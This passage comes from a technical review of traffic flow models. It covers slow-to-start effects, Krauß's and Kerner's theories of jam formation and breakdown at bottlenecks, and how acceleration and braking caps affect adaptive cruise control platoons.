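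Time headways became much longer below about 5 m/s (18 km/h), and not only for accelerating cars, so cars leaving a jam slowly would explain only part of the increase. Wagner could match the data in simulation only by assuming that drivers in general keep longer headways at these speeds. That assumption would also lower the outflow from a jam, but it describes cautious following at low speed more than a delay in setting off.

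Part of the increase would occur even without extra caution. A driver who keeps two metres plus one second's travel behind the car ahead has a time headway of 1.4 seconds at 5 m/s and 3 seconds at 1 m/s, because the two metres take longer to cover at the lower speed. Wagner also cautions that there were too few data from jammed traffic to draw firm conclusions about headways there. A better test would follow each car as it leaves a jam and record when it starts relative to the car ahead.

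### Krauß's three classes

Slow starting can also occur in a model that has no rule for it. Krauß (1998), in *Microscopic Modeling of Traffic Flow*, developed a collision-free model whose main parameters are the largest acceleration a and the largest deceleration b. Each driver works out the highest speed from which it would still be possible to stop safely if the car ahead braked. For a car at speed v, with a gap g to a car at speed u and a reaction time τ, this safe speed is

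v_safe = u + (g − uτ) / [(v + u)/(2b) + τ]

In each one-second step, the car takes the lowest of three speeds: the safe speed, the top speed, and its current speed plus a. It then slows by a random amount between zero and εa, where ε sets the strength of driver error. If ε is zero, the model produces no jams. In a later thesis that re-examined the model, Eissfeldt attributes its slow starting to how the errors work at low speed, where a car's speed cannot fall below zero.

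The parameter b limits braking, but it also determines how early a driver reacts. Suppose a driver with a one-second reaction time is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a car at 10 m/s. If b is 4.5 m/s², the safe speed is about 16.9 m/s, so the driver begins to brake. If b is unlimited, the safe speed is the gap divided by the reaction time, or 40 m/s, so the driver does not brake yet. In one of Eissfeldt's simulations, b was 8 m/s², but cars typically braked at only about 1.6 m/s².

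In *Boundary-induced phase transitions in a space-continuous traffic model*, Namazi, Eissfeldt and colleagues simulate traffic with an acceleration of 0.1 and a deceleration of 0.6 car lengths per second squared, or about 0.8 and 4.5 m/s² at 7.5 metres per car. Between about 13 and 19 cars per kilometre, either free flow or a jam could persist, depending on how the traffic started.

Krauß sorted the model's behaviour into three classes. In one, acceleration is high and no jams form, because a slowed car regains its speed so quickly that the disturbance disappears before it affects many others. Eissfeldt found that when braking is very strong, this requires an acceleration above about 12.3 m/s². That would take a car from 0 to 100 km/h in 2.3 seconds, so ordinary cars cannot prevent jams in this way.

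When acceleration is low and deceleration is very high, jams form but stay limited in size. Krauß found no capacity drop in this case and no range of densities in which free flow was metastable. The traffic behaves much like the original Nagel–Schreckenberg model, which has no slow-to-start rule.

When both are low, traffic separates into a large jam and free flow. Outflow from the jam is below the maximum flow, and only this class has the metastable flow described earlier.

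### Does deceleration decide whether jams nucleate?

Eissfeldt's simulations support the claim that acceleration determines whether jams form, but not the claim that deceleration determines whether they form by nucleation. The three classes suggest that both claims are true, and if they were, a tester could study the acceleration and deceleration limits separately.

Eissfeldt reproduced Krauß's boundary between traffic with jams and traffic without them, but found a different boundary between the two classes with jams. Krauß had located that boundary by looking for stopped cars in traffic at the density found downstream of a jam. Eissfeldt repeated this measurement in three ways, including one with an endless jam at the start of an open road. In all three, stopped cars disappeared below an acceleration of about 6 m/s², almost regardless of the braking limit. Below that value, free flow could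 always exceed the jam outflow, even with unlimited braking.

Braking did affect how long this high flow lasted. With an acceleration of 3 m/s² and a braking limit of 7.5 m/s², evenly spaced traffic at 22 to 26 cars per kilometre lasted for a million steps. At 27 cars per kilometre it broke down about a thousand times sooner than at 26. With unlimited braking, the time to breakdown also rose steeply as density fell, but it no longer appeared to become infinite. So in this model stronger braking makes free flow more vulnerable to driver error, but doesn't by itself determine whether high flow is possible.

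Krauß may have missed the high flow because of how the simulations started. When Eissfeldt started the cars from rest instead of at speed, traffic broke down sooner, and with unlimited braking the high flow disappeared. A controller test that starts every run with stationary cars may also never reach the metastable free flow it is supposed to examine.

Another problem with reading a as an acceleration cap is that the random speed loss is proportional to a, so raising a also makes driver errors larger. Eissfeldt found that within the range where jams occur, raising a makes high flow less stable, and attributed this to the larger errors. A designer can raise a car's acceleration cap without making its speed more erratic, so this result doesn't show that a higher cap would destabilise real traffic.

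### Stable free flow and stable jam fronts

Nagel and colleagues object to Krauß's classification for a different reason. Krauß assumed that if free flow is stable near its maximum, the front of a jam is stable too, but in their simulations these were separate properties.

They tested free flow by starting evenly spaced cars at speed and waiting for the first one to stop. They tested the jam front by simulating cars leaving an endless jam. The zone between the standing cars and the free-flowing ones settles to a fixed width if the front is stable and keeps widening if it is unstable. The table converts their accelerations and decelerations to metric units at 7.5 metres per car.

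| Model and settings | Free flow near its maximum | Jam front |
|---|---|---|
| Krauß's model, a = 1.5 m/s², b = 4.5 m/s², ε = 1 | Stable | Stable |
| Krauß's model, a = 7.5 m/s², unlimited braking, ε = 1 | Unstable | Stable |
| Krauß's model, a = 1.5 m/s², b = 4.5 m/s², ε = 1.5 | Unstable | Unstable |
| CA model without random braking at top speed | Stable | Unstable |

With 5,000 cars and the settings in the first row, free flow and jams both persisted for up to a billion one-second steps, or more than 30 years, at densities between about 23 and 27 cars per kilometre. If the analogy with supersaturated vapour holds, random errors should eventually start a jam. Nagel and colleagues could not rule this out over even longer times, but they note that if noisy traffic can remain stable at high flow, it should be possible to stabilise such flow on real roads.

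The first and third rows differ only in driver error. Both properties changed while a and b stayed the same, so the two limits alone cannot determine the type of traffic. Acceleration still matters, because driver error in this model is partly a loss of acceleration. On a clear road, a car below top speed gains a(1 − ε/2) per second on average. Raising ε from 1 to 1.5 therefore halves the average acceleration, from 0.75 to about 0.38 m/s², and makes a stopped car fail to move in one step out of three. The cap remains 1.5 m/s² throughout, which is a good reason to measure the acceleration a car actually achieves.

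An unstable front also complicates the balance between inflow and outflow. The outflow is constant only beyond the front, and the front keeps widening, so a detector close to the jam would measure a different flow from one further downstream. Nagel and colleagues also found an unstable front in the slow-to-start model, for the settings they tried.

*Probabilistic Traffic Flow Breakdown In Stochastic Car Following Models* (Jost and Nagel, 2004) reports that changing a single parameter in a stochastic car-following model can determine whether traffic spontaneously separates into free-flowing and jammed regions. Before using such a model to compare controllers, a tester would have to check that its parameters reproduce the kind of breakdown seen on real roads.

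### Mechanical limits and overreaction together

In *Mechanical restriction versus human overreaction triggering congested traffic states*, Lee, Barlovic and colleagues combined a simple description of driver psychology with realistic limits on acceleration (1.5 m/s²) and braking (3 m/s²). Because a car cannot stop instantly, its driver must choose a speed that leaves enough room to brake.

Drivers also switch between two states, optimistic and defensive. A driver is optimistic if the car ahead is at least as fast as their own and the second car ahead is at least as fast as the first, or if the second car is close to top speed. Otherwise, the driver is defensive. Optimistic drivers consider their safety for only about the next three seconds and follow more closely than the strict rule allows. Defensive drivers leave up to six metres of extra space.

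The model also includes slow starting. Each second, a car may randomly lose 1.5 m/s, with a probability that falls from 0.32 at standstill to 0.11 at 7.5 m/s and above.

With 1,800 cars per hour on the main road and 550 more from a ramp, synchronized flow formed at the ramp. Narrow jams appeared further upstream and merged into a few wide ones. With 1,300 cars per hour on the main road and 650 from the ramp, the congestion stayed near the ramp. Lee and colleagues adjusted the two probabilities of random slowing, not the acceleration cap, to reproduce a jam outflow of about 1,800 cars per hour and jams that moved upstream at about 15 km/h.

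Despite the paper's title, the model does not establish whether mechanical limits or overreaction trigger congestion, because Lee and colleagues present results only with the limits, the two driver states and slow starting all active. Removing each in turn would show what it contributes. In Physical Review Focus' *The Computer Minds the Commuter*, the transportation researcher James Banks welcomed the attempt to start from the driver but called the description "pretty simplistic".

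### Capacity drop from bounded and random acceleration

The capacity drop on real roads is usually 5 to 20 percent, according to *A geometric Brownian motion car-following model* (Yuan, Laval and colleagues, 2018). The drop is larger in the example of Barlovic and colleagues, where outflow is about 39 percent below the flow of evenly spaced traffic at 20 cars per kilometre. With an average wait of 1.4 steps instead of 2, the slow-to-start formula would give a drop of about 16.5 percent, so even a slight hesitation could account for the usual range.

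But slow starting cannot fully explain the drop, which also occurs in queues that keep moving. Yuan and colleagues use detector data from three-lane sections of the Dutch A4 and A12 motorways. In a straight-line fit to these data, a stationary queue releases about 5,000 cars per hour across the three lanes, and the flow rises by about 29 cars per hour for each km/h of speed in the queue. A queue moving at 50 km/h would therefore release about 6,450 cars per hour. The drop was about 26 percent for a stationary queue and smaller for faster-moving queues.

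Bounded acceleration can explain part of this. Suppose a car changes lanes at 15 m/s and ends up behind a car doing 25 m/s. If it accelerates at 1 m/s², it takes ten seconds to match that speed and falls 50 metres further behind. At 2 m/s², it falls only 25 metres further behind. A car doing 25 m/s covers 50 metres in two seconds, so the larger gap is about enough for one more car. The acceleration cap opens this gap because the two cars start at different speeds. No such gap opens when all cars start from rest and speed up in the same way, as in the earlier calculation of jam outflow.

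The capacity drop also occurs without lane changes. *A parsimonious model for the formation of oscillations in car-following models* (Laval, Toth and Zhou, 2014) provides a mechanism that could explain this, although its subject is stop-and-go waves. The model adds random variation to the acceleration that drivers choose when nothing is in their way. Each car then takes whichever position is further back, the one its own acceleration would give it or the one that following the car ahead allows. Drivers are as likely to accelerate too hard as too gently, but accelerating too gently opens a gap, while the car ahead prevents any gain from accelerating too hard. Once the car ahead has reached free-flow speed, a follower limited to the same speed cannot close the gap.

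Laval and colleagues produced stop-and-go waves in this way without lane changes, and report that the waves agree well with observations. Their acceleration data came from one driver, who started 15 times from the front of the line at a red light. The model's random variation is the same size at every speed. Yuan and colleagues found that the model does not reproduce the relationship between queue speed and outflow observed in the Netherlands.

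Yuan and colleagues looked again at the 15 starts and found that the driver's acceleration varied less at higher speeds. Its standard deviation fell from nearly 0.5 m/s² near standstill to about 0.1 m/s² at 25 m/s. They therefore replaced the constant noise with noise that shrinks as the car approaches its free-flow speed:

dv = (v_f − v)β dt + (v_f − v)σ dW

Here v_f is the free-flow speed, β sets how quickly the car approaches it, σ sets the strength of the noise and dW is a random change over the short time dt. A car leaving a slow queue spends more time at speeds where its acceleration is erratic, so larger gaps open and the outflow falls.

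This model reproduced a capacity drop that depends on the speed in the queue. Yuan and colleagues also used it to simulate 250 cars. Speed variation grew quickly along the front of the line and then levelled off, and its growth over the first 25 cars was close to that measured in the 25-car experiment in Hefei. The evidence for how the noise depends on speed is weaker, since it comes from a single driver.

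Xu and Laval (2020), in *Statistical inference for two-regime stochastic car-following models*, found that the model no longer produces realistic stop-and-go waves if the noise vanishes at free-flow speed. They added a parameter m so that the noise reaches zero at m times the desired speed. With m = 1 their model is the same as Yuan and colleagues', and with a very large m it has the constant noise of Laval and colleagues' model. In simulations of 25 cars leaving a queue, only values of m below about 2 reproduced the observed relationship between queue speed and outflow.

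Xu and Laval then fitted the model to recorded car positions from two car-following experiments. The noise was closer to the constant kind, which explains stop-and-go waves but not the Dutch outflow data. The fitted parameters were similar in repeated runs of the same experiment but differed between the two experiments. A simulation of human drivers fitted to one road may therefore give the wrong jam outflow on another.

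## The over-acceleration account of traffic breakdown

Kerner uses acceleration to explain how free flow at a bottleneck turns into a lasting queue. When cars merge from a ramp, drivers on the main road slow down a little. Some then match the speed of a slower car ahead, which Kerner calls speed adaptation, and this carries the slowdown upstream. Others speed up again, which removes the slowdown. Free flow lasts as long as speeding up outweighs speed adaptation.

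According to Kerner, over-acceleration (acceleration out of a slowdown) becomes abruptly less likely once flow is synchronized, because the gaps between cars are smaller. At 2,000 cars per hour, the distance from one front bumper to the next is 60 metres at 120 km/h but only 30 metres at 60 km/h, where cars get in each other's way.

The theory is meant to explain a pattern in detector data from a German motorway. A region of slow but moving traffic formed at one bottleneck and travelled upstream to another, where traffic was still flowing freely. Congestion then formed at the second bottleneck and stayed there. Kerner takes this as evidence that the free flow had been metastable, and that the slow region was a disturbance above the critical size.

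### The 2023 model

In *Breakdown in vehicular traffic*, Kerner compares each car's gap with two limits. The safe gap is the distance the car covers in one second, and the upper limit is the distance it covers in three seconds. At 108 km/h these are 30 and 90 metres. Between the two limits, the acceleration is

a = K(u − v) + α, if v is at least 80 km/h

a = K(u − v), if v is below 80 km/h

where v is the car's own speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, K is 0.8 s⁻¹ and α is 1 m/s². The term K(u − v) represents speed adaptation. It does not contain the gap, so a driver accepts any gap in the range and does not slow to a speed below that of the car ahead. At 70 km/h the tolerated gaps run from about 19 to 58 metres. With 7.5 metres per car, the same speed is therefore compatible with any flow between about 1,060 and 2,600 cars per hour.

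The constant α represents over-acceleration. If the car ahead holds 90 km/h, the follower accelerates until it is going α/K = 1.25 m/s faster, or 94.5 km/h, and closes the gap until it reaches the safe limit. Drivers with room to spare therefore slow down less than the car ahead, and a shallow slowdown fades as it passes back through the traffic. If the car ahead holds 70 km/h, the follower settles at 70 km/h and keeps its gap.

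When the gap exceeds the upper limit, the car accelerates at 2.5 m/s² up to a top speed of 120 km/h. When the gap is below the safe limit, the car follows the linear ACC rule introduced earlier, with a desired headway of 1 s. The constant for a gap error, K₁, is 0.15 s⁻², and the constant for a speed difference, K₂, is 0.95 s⁻¹. With this headway and K₁, string stability requires K₂ to be at least 0.925 s⁻¹, so the cars narrowly satisfy the condition. Kerner chose the constants to prevent the over-deceleration that this part of the model could otherwise produce.

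### How a passing slow region starts a lasting queue

Kerner simulated a single-lane road with ramps at 6 and 9 kilometres. The main road carried 2,250 cars per hour, and the ramp at 6 kilometres added 685. Merging cars slowed others, but speeds stayed above 80 km/h, so drivers still had the extra acceleration α and free flow persisted.

After 20 minutes, Kerner let about 13 cars enter from the ramp at 9 kilometres over two minutes, a rate of 400 per hour. They created a slow region that travelled upstream, where speeds fell below 80 km/h. When this region reached the ramp at 6 kilometres, drivers there lost the extra acceleration. Congestion formed and remained at the ramp, although no car had over-decelerated.

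The reverse transition, to free flow, also requires a disturbance above a critical size. In another simulation, cars travelled at 70 km/h with gaps of 27.5 metres, and one accelerated at 0.5 m/s². When it accelerated for 6.5 seconds, the car behind reached 77.9 km/h and the increase in speed faded from car to car. When it accelerated for 7 seconds, the car behind reached 81.9 km/h, above the threshold. The increase then grew from car to car and restored free flow, whereas in the classical instability a decrease in speed grows.

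The two inflows in the ramp simulation add up to 2,935 cars per hour, almost the maximum of 2,939 that a lane can carry at 120 km/h with a one-second headway and 7.5 metres per car. The Dutch motorway data of Yuan and colleagues imply a capacity of about 2,250 cars per hour per lane, so the simulated flow was about 30 percent higher than those roads could carry.

### What the speed threshold assumes

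Kerner included the 80 km/h threshold in the equations as a hypothesis about drivers, without deriving it from measurements of their acceleration. Metastability follows almost directly from this threshold, because drivers recover from a slowdown that stays above 80 km/h but have no extra acceleration in a deeper one. The simulations therefore show that a loss of acceleration is enough to cause breakdown without over-deceleration, but not that real breakdowns require it.

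An earlier model, described in Kerner's *Microscopic Theory of Traffic Flow Instability Governing Traffic Breakdown at Highway Bottlenecks* (2015), had no such sharp step and represented over-acceleration as a random event. Within the range of tolerated gaps, a driver who is already at least as fast as the car ahead may still speed up, with a probability of 7 percent per second up to 75.6 km/h, rising steadily to 15 percent at 91.8 km/h. Free flow was metastable in this model too, so the account does not depend on drivers changing their behaviour at one exact speed.

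In 2025, Kerner and Klenov found metastable free flow even with α set to zero. They extended the 2023 model so that the extra acceleration rises with the gap, from 0.1 m/s² at the safe gap to 2 m/s² at the upper limit. They also let cars beyond the upper limit close the gap gradually instead of accelerating at a constant rate. The table gives their results for a single lane with 2,000 cars per hour on the main road. At ramp flows within the range shown, either free flow or a queue can persist.

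| Longest tolerated headway | Extra acceleration above 80 km/h | Ramp flows with metastable free flow (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | None | None; congestion appears without a critical disturbance |
| 1.4 s | None | 217 to 372 |
| 2 s | 0.1 to 2 m/s² | 293 to 648 |
| 1.4 s | 0.1 to 2 m/s² | 280 to 807 |

The first two rows differ only in the longest headway that drivers tolerate. At 2,000 cars per hour and 120 km/h, the headway is about 1.6 seconds. Drivers who tolerate up to 2 seconds copy any slowdown ahead at once. Drivers who tolerate only 1.4 seconds are already trying to close the gap, and with the model's constants they would not begin to brake until the car ahead was about 10 km/h slower. In that case, cars approaching the ramp slow down less, and free flow can persist upstream of it.

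The metastable ranges in the table are also much wider than in Kerner's earlier simulation of linear ACC, where the range was less than two percent of the flow. In the last row, the total flow runs from 2,280 to 2,807 cars per hour, and the lower end is close to the capacity of the Dutch roads.

Ordinary gap-closing is enough to make free flow metastable in the second row, yet Kerner and Klenov still attribute the result to over-acceleration, because they define over-acceleration as any acceleration behaviour that makes free flow metastable at a bottleneck. *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* uses "traffic breakdown" as a synonym for the transition from metastable free flow to synchronized flow. Together, these definitions make it true by definition that breakdown depends on over-acceleration. The narrower, testable claim is that on real roads a slowdown becomes a queue because drivers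 fail to speed up, not because each one brakes to a lower speed than the last.

The definition also makes over-acceleration a property of both traffic and cars. Kerner and Klenov conclude that the same acceleration behaviour may or may not count as over-acceleration, depending on the flow and the other settings. Testing one car on an empty track therefore could not measure over-acceleration.

### Breakdown with and without over-deceleration

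Kerner and Klenov next tested whether over-deceleration affects breakdown by comparing two versions of the model on a road with 2,250 cars per hour upstream of the ramp. In one version, no car over-decelerated. In the other, cars travelling below 36 km/h responded more weakly to a wrong gap and to a slower car ahead, which led them to over-decelerate.

Free flow could persist indefinitely with up to 568 cars per hour from the ramp. In both versions, it broke down after about 24 minutes at 568.5 cars per hour and after about 3 minutes at 600. Kerner and Klenov also triggered an earlier breakdown by adding about four cars at a ramp further downstream, and over-deceleration again made no difference.

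Over-deceleration did affect the congestion that followed. Wide moving jams formed inside the queue only with over-deceleration; otherwise the queue kept moving, however slow it became. In Kerner's theory, then, over-acceleration governs breakdown, while over-deceleration governs the wide moving jams that form later. Someone who accepts the theory would still need to examine how a cruise controller brakes, because a controller that preserves free flow could make jams worse once a queue exists.

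The equal delays are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model has no random element and its two versions have identical rules above 36 km/h. They must therefore produce identical traffic until some car drops below that speed. The test shows that over-deceleration confined to very slow traffic does not affect a breakdown that begins at higher speeds, but the classical account places over-deceleration in fast, dense traffic. To test that account, a researcher would have to switch on over-deceleration at 80 to 120 km/h and see whether free flow broke down sooner.

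Kerner and Klenov justify the 36 km/h limit on the grounds that, in road data, moving jams emerge where synchronized flow is already slow. Kerner also argues that gaps before breakdown are too large for over-deceleration. Both claims are about real traffic, and both are assumptions in the simulation.

The comparison also does not isolate the cause of the wide jams, because the version with over-deceleration changes both how cars brake and how they start. It includes a minimum gap of five metres, and a stopped car waits until its gap exceeds this before it sets off, which Kerner and Klenov note is physically equivalent to a slow-to-start rule. Either change could have helped the jams to form or to last.

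In Kerner's earlier work, the delay before each stopped driver sets off is important to whether a wide jam survives. The front of the jam moves upstream by one car spacing each time another driver sets off. With 7.5 metres per car and an average delay of 1.74 seconds, it moves at about 15.5 km/h. If the headway in traffic approaching the jam is longer than this delay, cars leave the jam faster than they join it. In *Effect of Driver Behavior on Spatiotemporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks*, simulated synchronized flow with an average headway of 2.04 seconds produced no wide jams, while flow with an average headway of 1.39 seconds did.

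Kerner and Klenov also warn against judging models by the congestion they eventually produce. At a ramp flow of 600 cars per hour, wide jams followed the breakdown so quickly that the result resembled a classical model's, a resemblance they call "fraudulent". To distinguish the two accounts, an observer would need to know what happened in the minutes before the first jam.

### Braking distance and the critical speed

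In this model, traffic can remain in free flow for some time after a slowdown takes speeds below 80 km/h. In one run with 809 cars per hour entering from the ramp, free flow lasted about 32 minutes. The lowest speed at the ramp fell gradually during that time, reaching about 72 km/h while traffic upstream was still free. The critical speed, below which the slowdown spreads upstream, is therefore lower than the 80 km/h threshold in the equations.

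Kerner and Klenov attribute the critical speed to the limit on how hard cars can brake. When the speed at the ramp is lower, drivers must begin to brake further upstream, so they travel a longer stretch of road below 80 km/h without the extra acceleration. At a steady deceleration of 1 m/s², a car covers about 58 metres as it slows from 80 to 70 km/h, but about 150 metres as it slows from 80 to 50 km/h. At the critical speed, this stretch is long enough that speed adaptation outweighs over-acceleration, and the queue begins to grow.

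Braking therefore matters even in the over-acceleration account. If the explanation is right, cars that brake more gently should form a longer slow stretch and reach the critical point sooner. But gentle braking also lets the next driver slow less sharply, so the net effect is uncertain. A simulation that varied only the available deceleration could determine the net effect in the model. The explanation still depends on the assumed threshold, because without it the extra acceleration would not be missing on any stretch of road.

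### Over-acceleration and the acceleration cap

The maximum acceleration was 2.5 m/s² in all four rows of the table, but the highest ramp flow compatible with free flow varied from 372 to 807 cars per hour, and in one case free flow was not metastable. The differences came from when drivers chose to accelerate.

Raising the acceleration cap would not affect a driver in the 2023 model who follows at a steady 70 km/h with a tolerated gap, because the commanded acceleration is zero. An automated car with a powerful engine and a high cap could behave the same way if its software only matched the speed of the car ahead.

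A low cap could still weaken over-acceleration, but only if it is lower than the acceleration the car would otherwise use. With a cap of 0.5 m/s², half of α, the follower behind a car that holds 90 km/h would still reach 94.5 km/h if it had enough room, but it would take longer. Near the critical flow, that delay might let a slowdown spread, though it might not matter in lighter traffic.

### Can two-phase models explain the same breakdown?

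Two-phase models give drivers one preferred gap at each steady speed, while three-phase models allow a range of gaps. *Traffic Flow Theory*, a review from outside both camps, considers Kerner's three-phase theory well worked out and suggests that it may be harshly criticized mainly because Kerner insists that all other theories are wrong. Kerner and Klenov still hold that no standard model can explain nucleated breakdown from free flow to synchronized flow.

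Treiber and colleagues had presented an apparent counterexample in 2010. They simulated a ramp with the IDM, using a maximum acceleration of 1.2 m/s², a comfortable deceleration of 1.3 m/s² and a desired headway of one second. At some flows, merging cars alone did not disrupt free traffic, but a moving jam arriving from downstream set off a lasting queue at the ramp, in which traffic moved slowly and evenly. The IDM has no speed threshold and no range of tolerated gaps, yet the queue formed only after a large enough disturbance, as in Kerner's simulation.

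They also did the opposite, removing the range of gaps from a three-phase model that Kerner and Klenov published in 2002. In that model, the longest tolerated headway is k times the shortest, so setting k to 1 leaves a single gap for each speed. The model still produced essentially the same patterns at a ramp. *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow* describes three-phase theory as "incommensurable" with all earlier theories, a word the philosopher Thomas Kuhn used to explain changes of scientific paradigm. That claim is hard to reconcile with this result, because changing one number turned one kind of model into the other.

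Treiber and colleagues prefer the simpler models. The three-phase model needs 19 update rules and 16 constants for a single lane, while the IDM has five parameters. The three-phase model also produced waves that travelled upstream through congestion at more than 40 km/h, whereas observed waves travel at 15 to 20 km/h. However, Treiber and colleagues chose the IDM's parameters to make traffic at maximum flow metastable. Like Kerner's threshold, that choice is sufficient to produce a nucleated breakdown.

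Kerner replied in December 2010 in *Effect of Driver Behavior on Spatiotemporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks*. One of his objections concerns road data that Schönhof and Helbing had interpreted as showing jams growing directly out of free flow, away from any ramp. Kerner and Klenov had re-examined the data and found that synchronized flow formed first, at an off-ramp, and only later turned into a wide jam. This finding counts against models in which free flow always turns directly into a jam, but not against the IDM simulation, in which a slowly moving queue formed at the ramp.

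Kerner also objects to two-phase models in which traffic becomes stable again at high density and forms a uniform, slow queue. In Kerner's simulation of a wide jam with such a queue in front of it, the front of the jam moved more slowly than it would next to free flow. On real roads, according to Kerner, the front keeps the same speed whatever traffic lies ahead. Kerner therefore rejects these uniform queues, and the patterns that arise from them, as having no relation to real traffic.

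The objection does not apply to the IDM settings described above. Treiber and colleagues note that the IDM has a stable, very dense state only if the standstill gap is smaller than the maximum acceleration times the square of the desired headway. For their settings that product is 1.2 metres and the standstill gap is 2 metres, so the state does not exist.

Kerner's remaining objection is that a simulated pattern may look like a real one without explaining it, especially when researchers can choose the starting conditions. This is fair, but it also applies to the 2023 simulation, which Kerner defends by pointing to its resemblance to detector data. Treiber and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, in which researchers would fit each model to one set of measurements, test its predictions on another, and take into account how many parameters it needed.

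### What car trajectories show

The 25-car experiment in Hefei supports one part of the three-phase theory, because drivers did not keep a fixed gap at a given speed. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2015 that the length of the whole line also differed markedly between runs with about the same average speed.

*Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2014) compared four classical models with the measurements. In all four, speed variation grew ever faster towards the back of the line, unlike in the experiment. When the researchers let the desired headway in the IDM jump at random between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds, about once every seven seconds, the model closely matched the measured growth.

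That result does not show whether the range of gaps or the random behaviour is responsible, because the change introduced both. The classical models also contained noise, but very little. If the random term changed at every 0.1-second step, its strength was about 0.04 m/s^1.5, roughly one-fifteenth of the value Treiber and Kesting later fitted to a similar experiment. Treiber and Kesting reproduced most of the measured growth with stronger noise and a single desired headway.

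Later analysis of the trajectories gives more support to speed adaptation. *On the role of speed adaptation and spacing indifference in traffic instability* (2016) reports that drivers' acceleration depended more on the speed difference from the car ahead than on the distance to it. The growth of small oscillations depended mainly on random factors, while the growth of larger ones also depended on how drivers responded to speed differences. In a model based on these findings, reaction delay affected the growth of oscillations only slightly, but the limits of the tolerated range affected it significantly. This weakens the case for late reactions as the main cause, at least at the speeds tested.

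A model can include a range of gaps without adopting the rest of Kerner's theory. *Improved 2D Intelligent Driver Model simulating synchronized flow and evolution concavity* (2016) adds such a range to the IDM. The modified model simulates synchronized flow and matches the growth of speed variation in the Hefei experiment.

None of these results tests over-acceleration. The Hefei drivers could not overtake and had no ramp to pass, and the 2014 analysis covers only runs with the leader driving at 50 km/h or less. In Kerner's 2023 model, α is zero at those speeds, so the model would behave the same way whether or not real drivers over-accelerate on a motorway.

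A direct test would need the trajectories of cars passing a busy ramp before, during and after a breakdown. Researchers could select drivers who had slowed to the same speed and measure the proportion who sped up again within, say, ten seconds. To support the over-acceleration account, this proportion would have to fall before the queue begins to spread upstream, and without each driver first braking to a lower speed than the car ahead. A fall after the breakdown would not be enough, because drivers in any queue have less room to accelerate.

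## Acceleration and braking limits inside a cruise controller

The string-stability condition for linear ACC leaves out the caps that a real controller puts on its acceleration and braking commands. While a car is at a cap, its acceleration doesn't depend on the gap or the speed difference, so the constants K₁ and K₂ have no effect. A car that meets the condition can then make a larger speed change than the car ahead did.

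### Platoons that never reach their caps

In *Nonlinear dynamics of autonomous vehicles with limits on acceleration*, L. C. Davis found that every follower's acceleration stays within the caps when the speed-difference gain K₂ equals 1/τ. This holds if the cars start in equilibrium, with equal speeds and the desired gaps, and the leader's acceleration also stays within the caps.

A short derivation shows why. Let E = g − τv be the gap error. The gap changes at the rate u − v, so

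dE/dt = (u − v) − τa

With K₂ = 1/τ, the linear rule gives τa = τK₁E + (u − v). The speed differences cancel, which leaves

dE/dt = −τK₁E

An error that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, however the leader drives. The rule reduces to a = (u − v)/τ, and its solution is

a(t) = (1/τ) ∫ a_ahead(s) e^(−(t − s)/τ) ds, taken from 0 to t

This is a weighted average of the past accelerations of the car ahead, with weights that add up to less than one. It cannot exceed the largest of those accelerations, and the same argument applies to each car in turn.

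The proof assumes identical cars that respond instantly and whose speeds stay between zero and the maximum. Acceleration and deceleration have the same cap, which was 1 m/s² in the simulations. Cars slow down only by reducing engine power, because Davis reserves the brakes for emergencies, so the result covers gentle driving.

The same gain appears in a stricter version of string stability. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* calls a line of cars "overdamped" if disturbances die away along it without oscillating. For the linear rule, the paper's condition for this reduces to K₂ ≥ 1/τ.

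Some other combinations of K₁ and K₂ are string-stable but can still lead to collisions. Davis found this by simulating ten cars with a one-second headway behind a leader that switched between +1 and −1 m/s² every ten seconds. For a leader that decelerates to a standstill at the braking limit, Davis found that K₁ > 1/τ² and K₂ > 2√K₁ − K₁τ together prevent a collision. At a one-second headway, the first condition requires K₁ to exceed 1 s⁻², more than three times the 0.3 s⁻² that Kerner used for ACC.

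Real cars also respond to commands with a delay. When Davis added a powertrain lag, the controller needed extra feedback on the car's own acceleration, and no single feedback strength prevented collisions at every lag. Because the lag changes with engine speed, the controller might have to adjust the feedback while driving.

Briefly reaching a cap does not always cause harm. In another of Davis's simulations, one car started at 24 m/s in a line moving at 20 m/s. That car and the one behind it reached the cap, but the third did not, and the disturbance shrank along the line. The gap error when a car comes off its cap matters more than whether it reached the cap.

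### When the leader accelerates harder than the cap allows

If the leader's acceleration exceeds the cap, the averaging argument fails for the first follower. That car accelerates at the cap, and its gap error grows while the leader is faster by more than the headway τ times the cap. With a one-second headway and a cap of 1 m/s², the error grows while the leader is more than 1 m/s faster.

In this illustrative example, which does not come from a published study, a leader gains 10 m/s at 2 m/s², which takes five seconds. The follower starts at the same speed but is capped at 1 m/s², so it takes ten seconds. By the time their speeds match, the gap has grown by 25 metres. At a one-second headway, the target gap grows by only 10 metres, which leaves a surplus of 15 metres. To close that surplus, the follower must overshoot the leader's speed.

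No choice of K₁ and K₂ can prevent this, because no controller can accelerate harder than its cap. The constants affect only the size of the overshoot. With Kerner's string-stable values of 0.3 and 0.9, the command takes about 0.8 seconds to reach the cap, so the surplus grows to about 18 metres. The follower's speed then peaks about 3 m/s above the leader's new speed. Without the cap, the overshoot would be less than 0.1 m/s.

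Braking works the same way in reverse. Suppose the leader slows by 10 m/s at 7 m/s² and the follower's braking is capped at 3.5 m/s². The gap shrinks by about 7 metres before the speeds match. The follower's target gap shrinks by 10 metres, so the follower does not need to widen the gap, and its speed does not undershoot the leader's.

In general, for a speed change Δv, the cap forces an overshoot or undershoot if

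Δv (1/a_follower − 1/a_leader) > 2τ

where a_follower is the cap and a_leader is the leader's acceleration or deceleration. In the first example, any speed gain above 4 m/s would be enough. In the second, the leader would have to slow by more than 14 m/s. A longer headway raises both thresholds.

This condition leaves out delay. If the follower responds D seconds late, the gap changes by a further Δv × D, and the right-hand side becomes 2(τ − D). In the braking example, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 3 metres, just enough to cause an undershoot. When the delay is longer than the headway, the follower overshoots even if it can accelerate as hard as the leader.

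With Davis's gain and identical caps, only the first follower reaches its limit. The second follows a car that never exceeds the caps, so it also stays within them and does not add to the overshoot.

### The limits in openpilot and in three cars on sale

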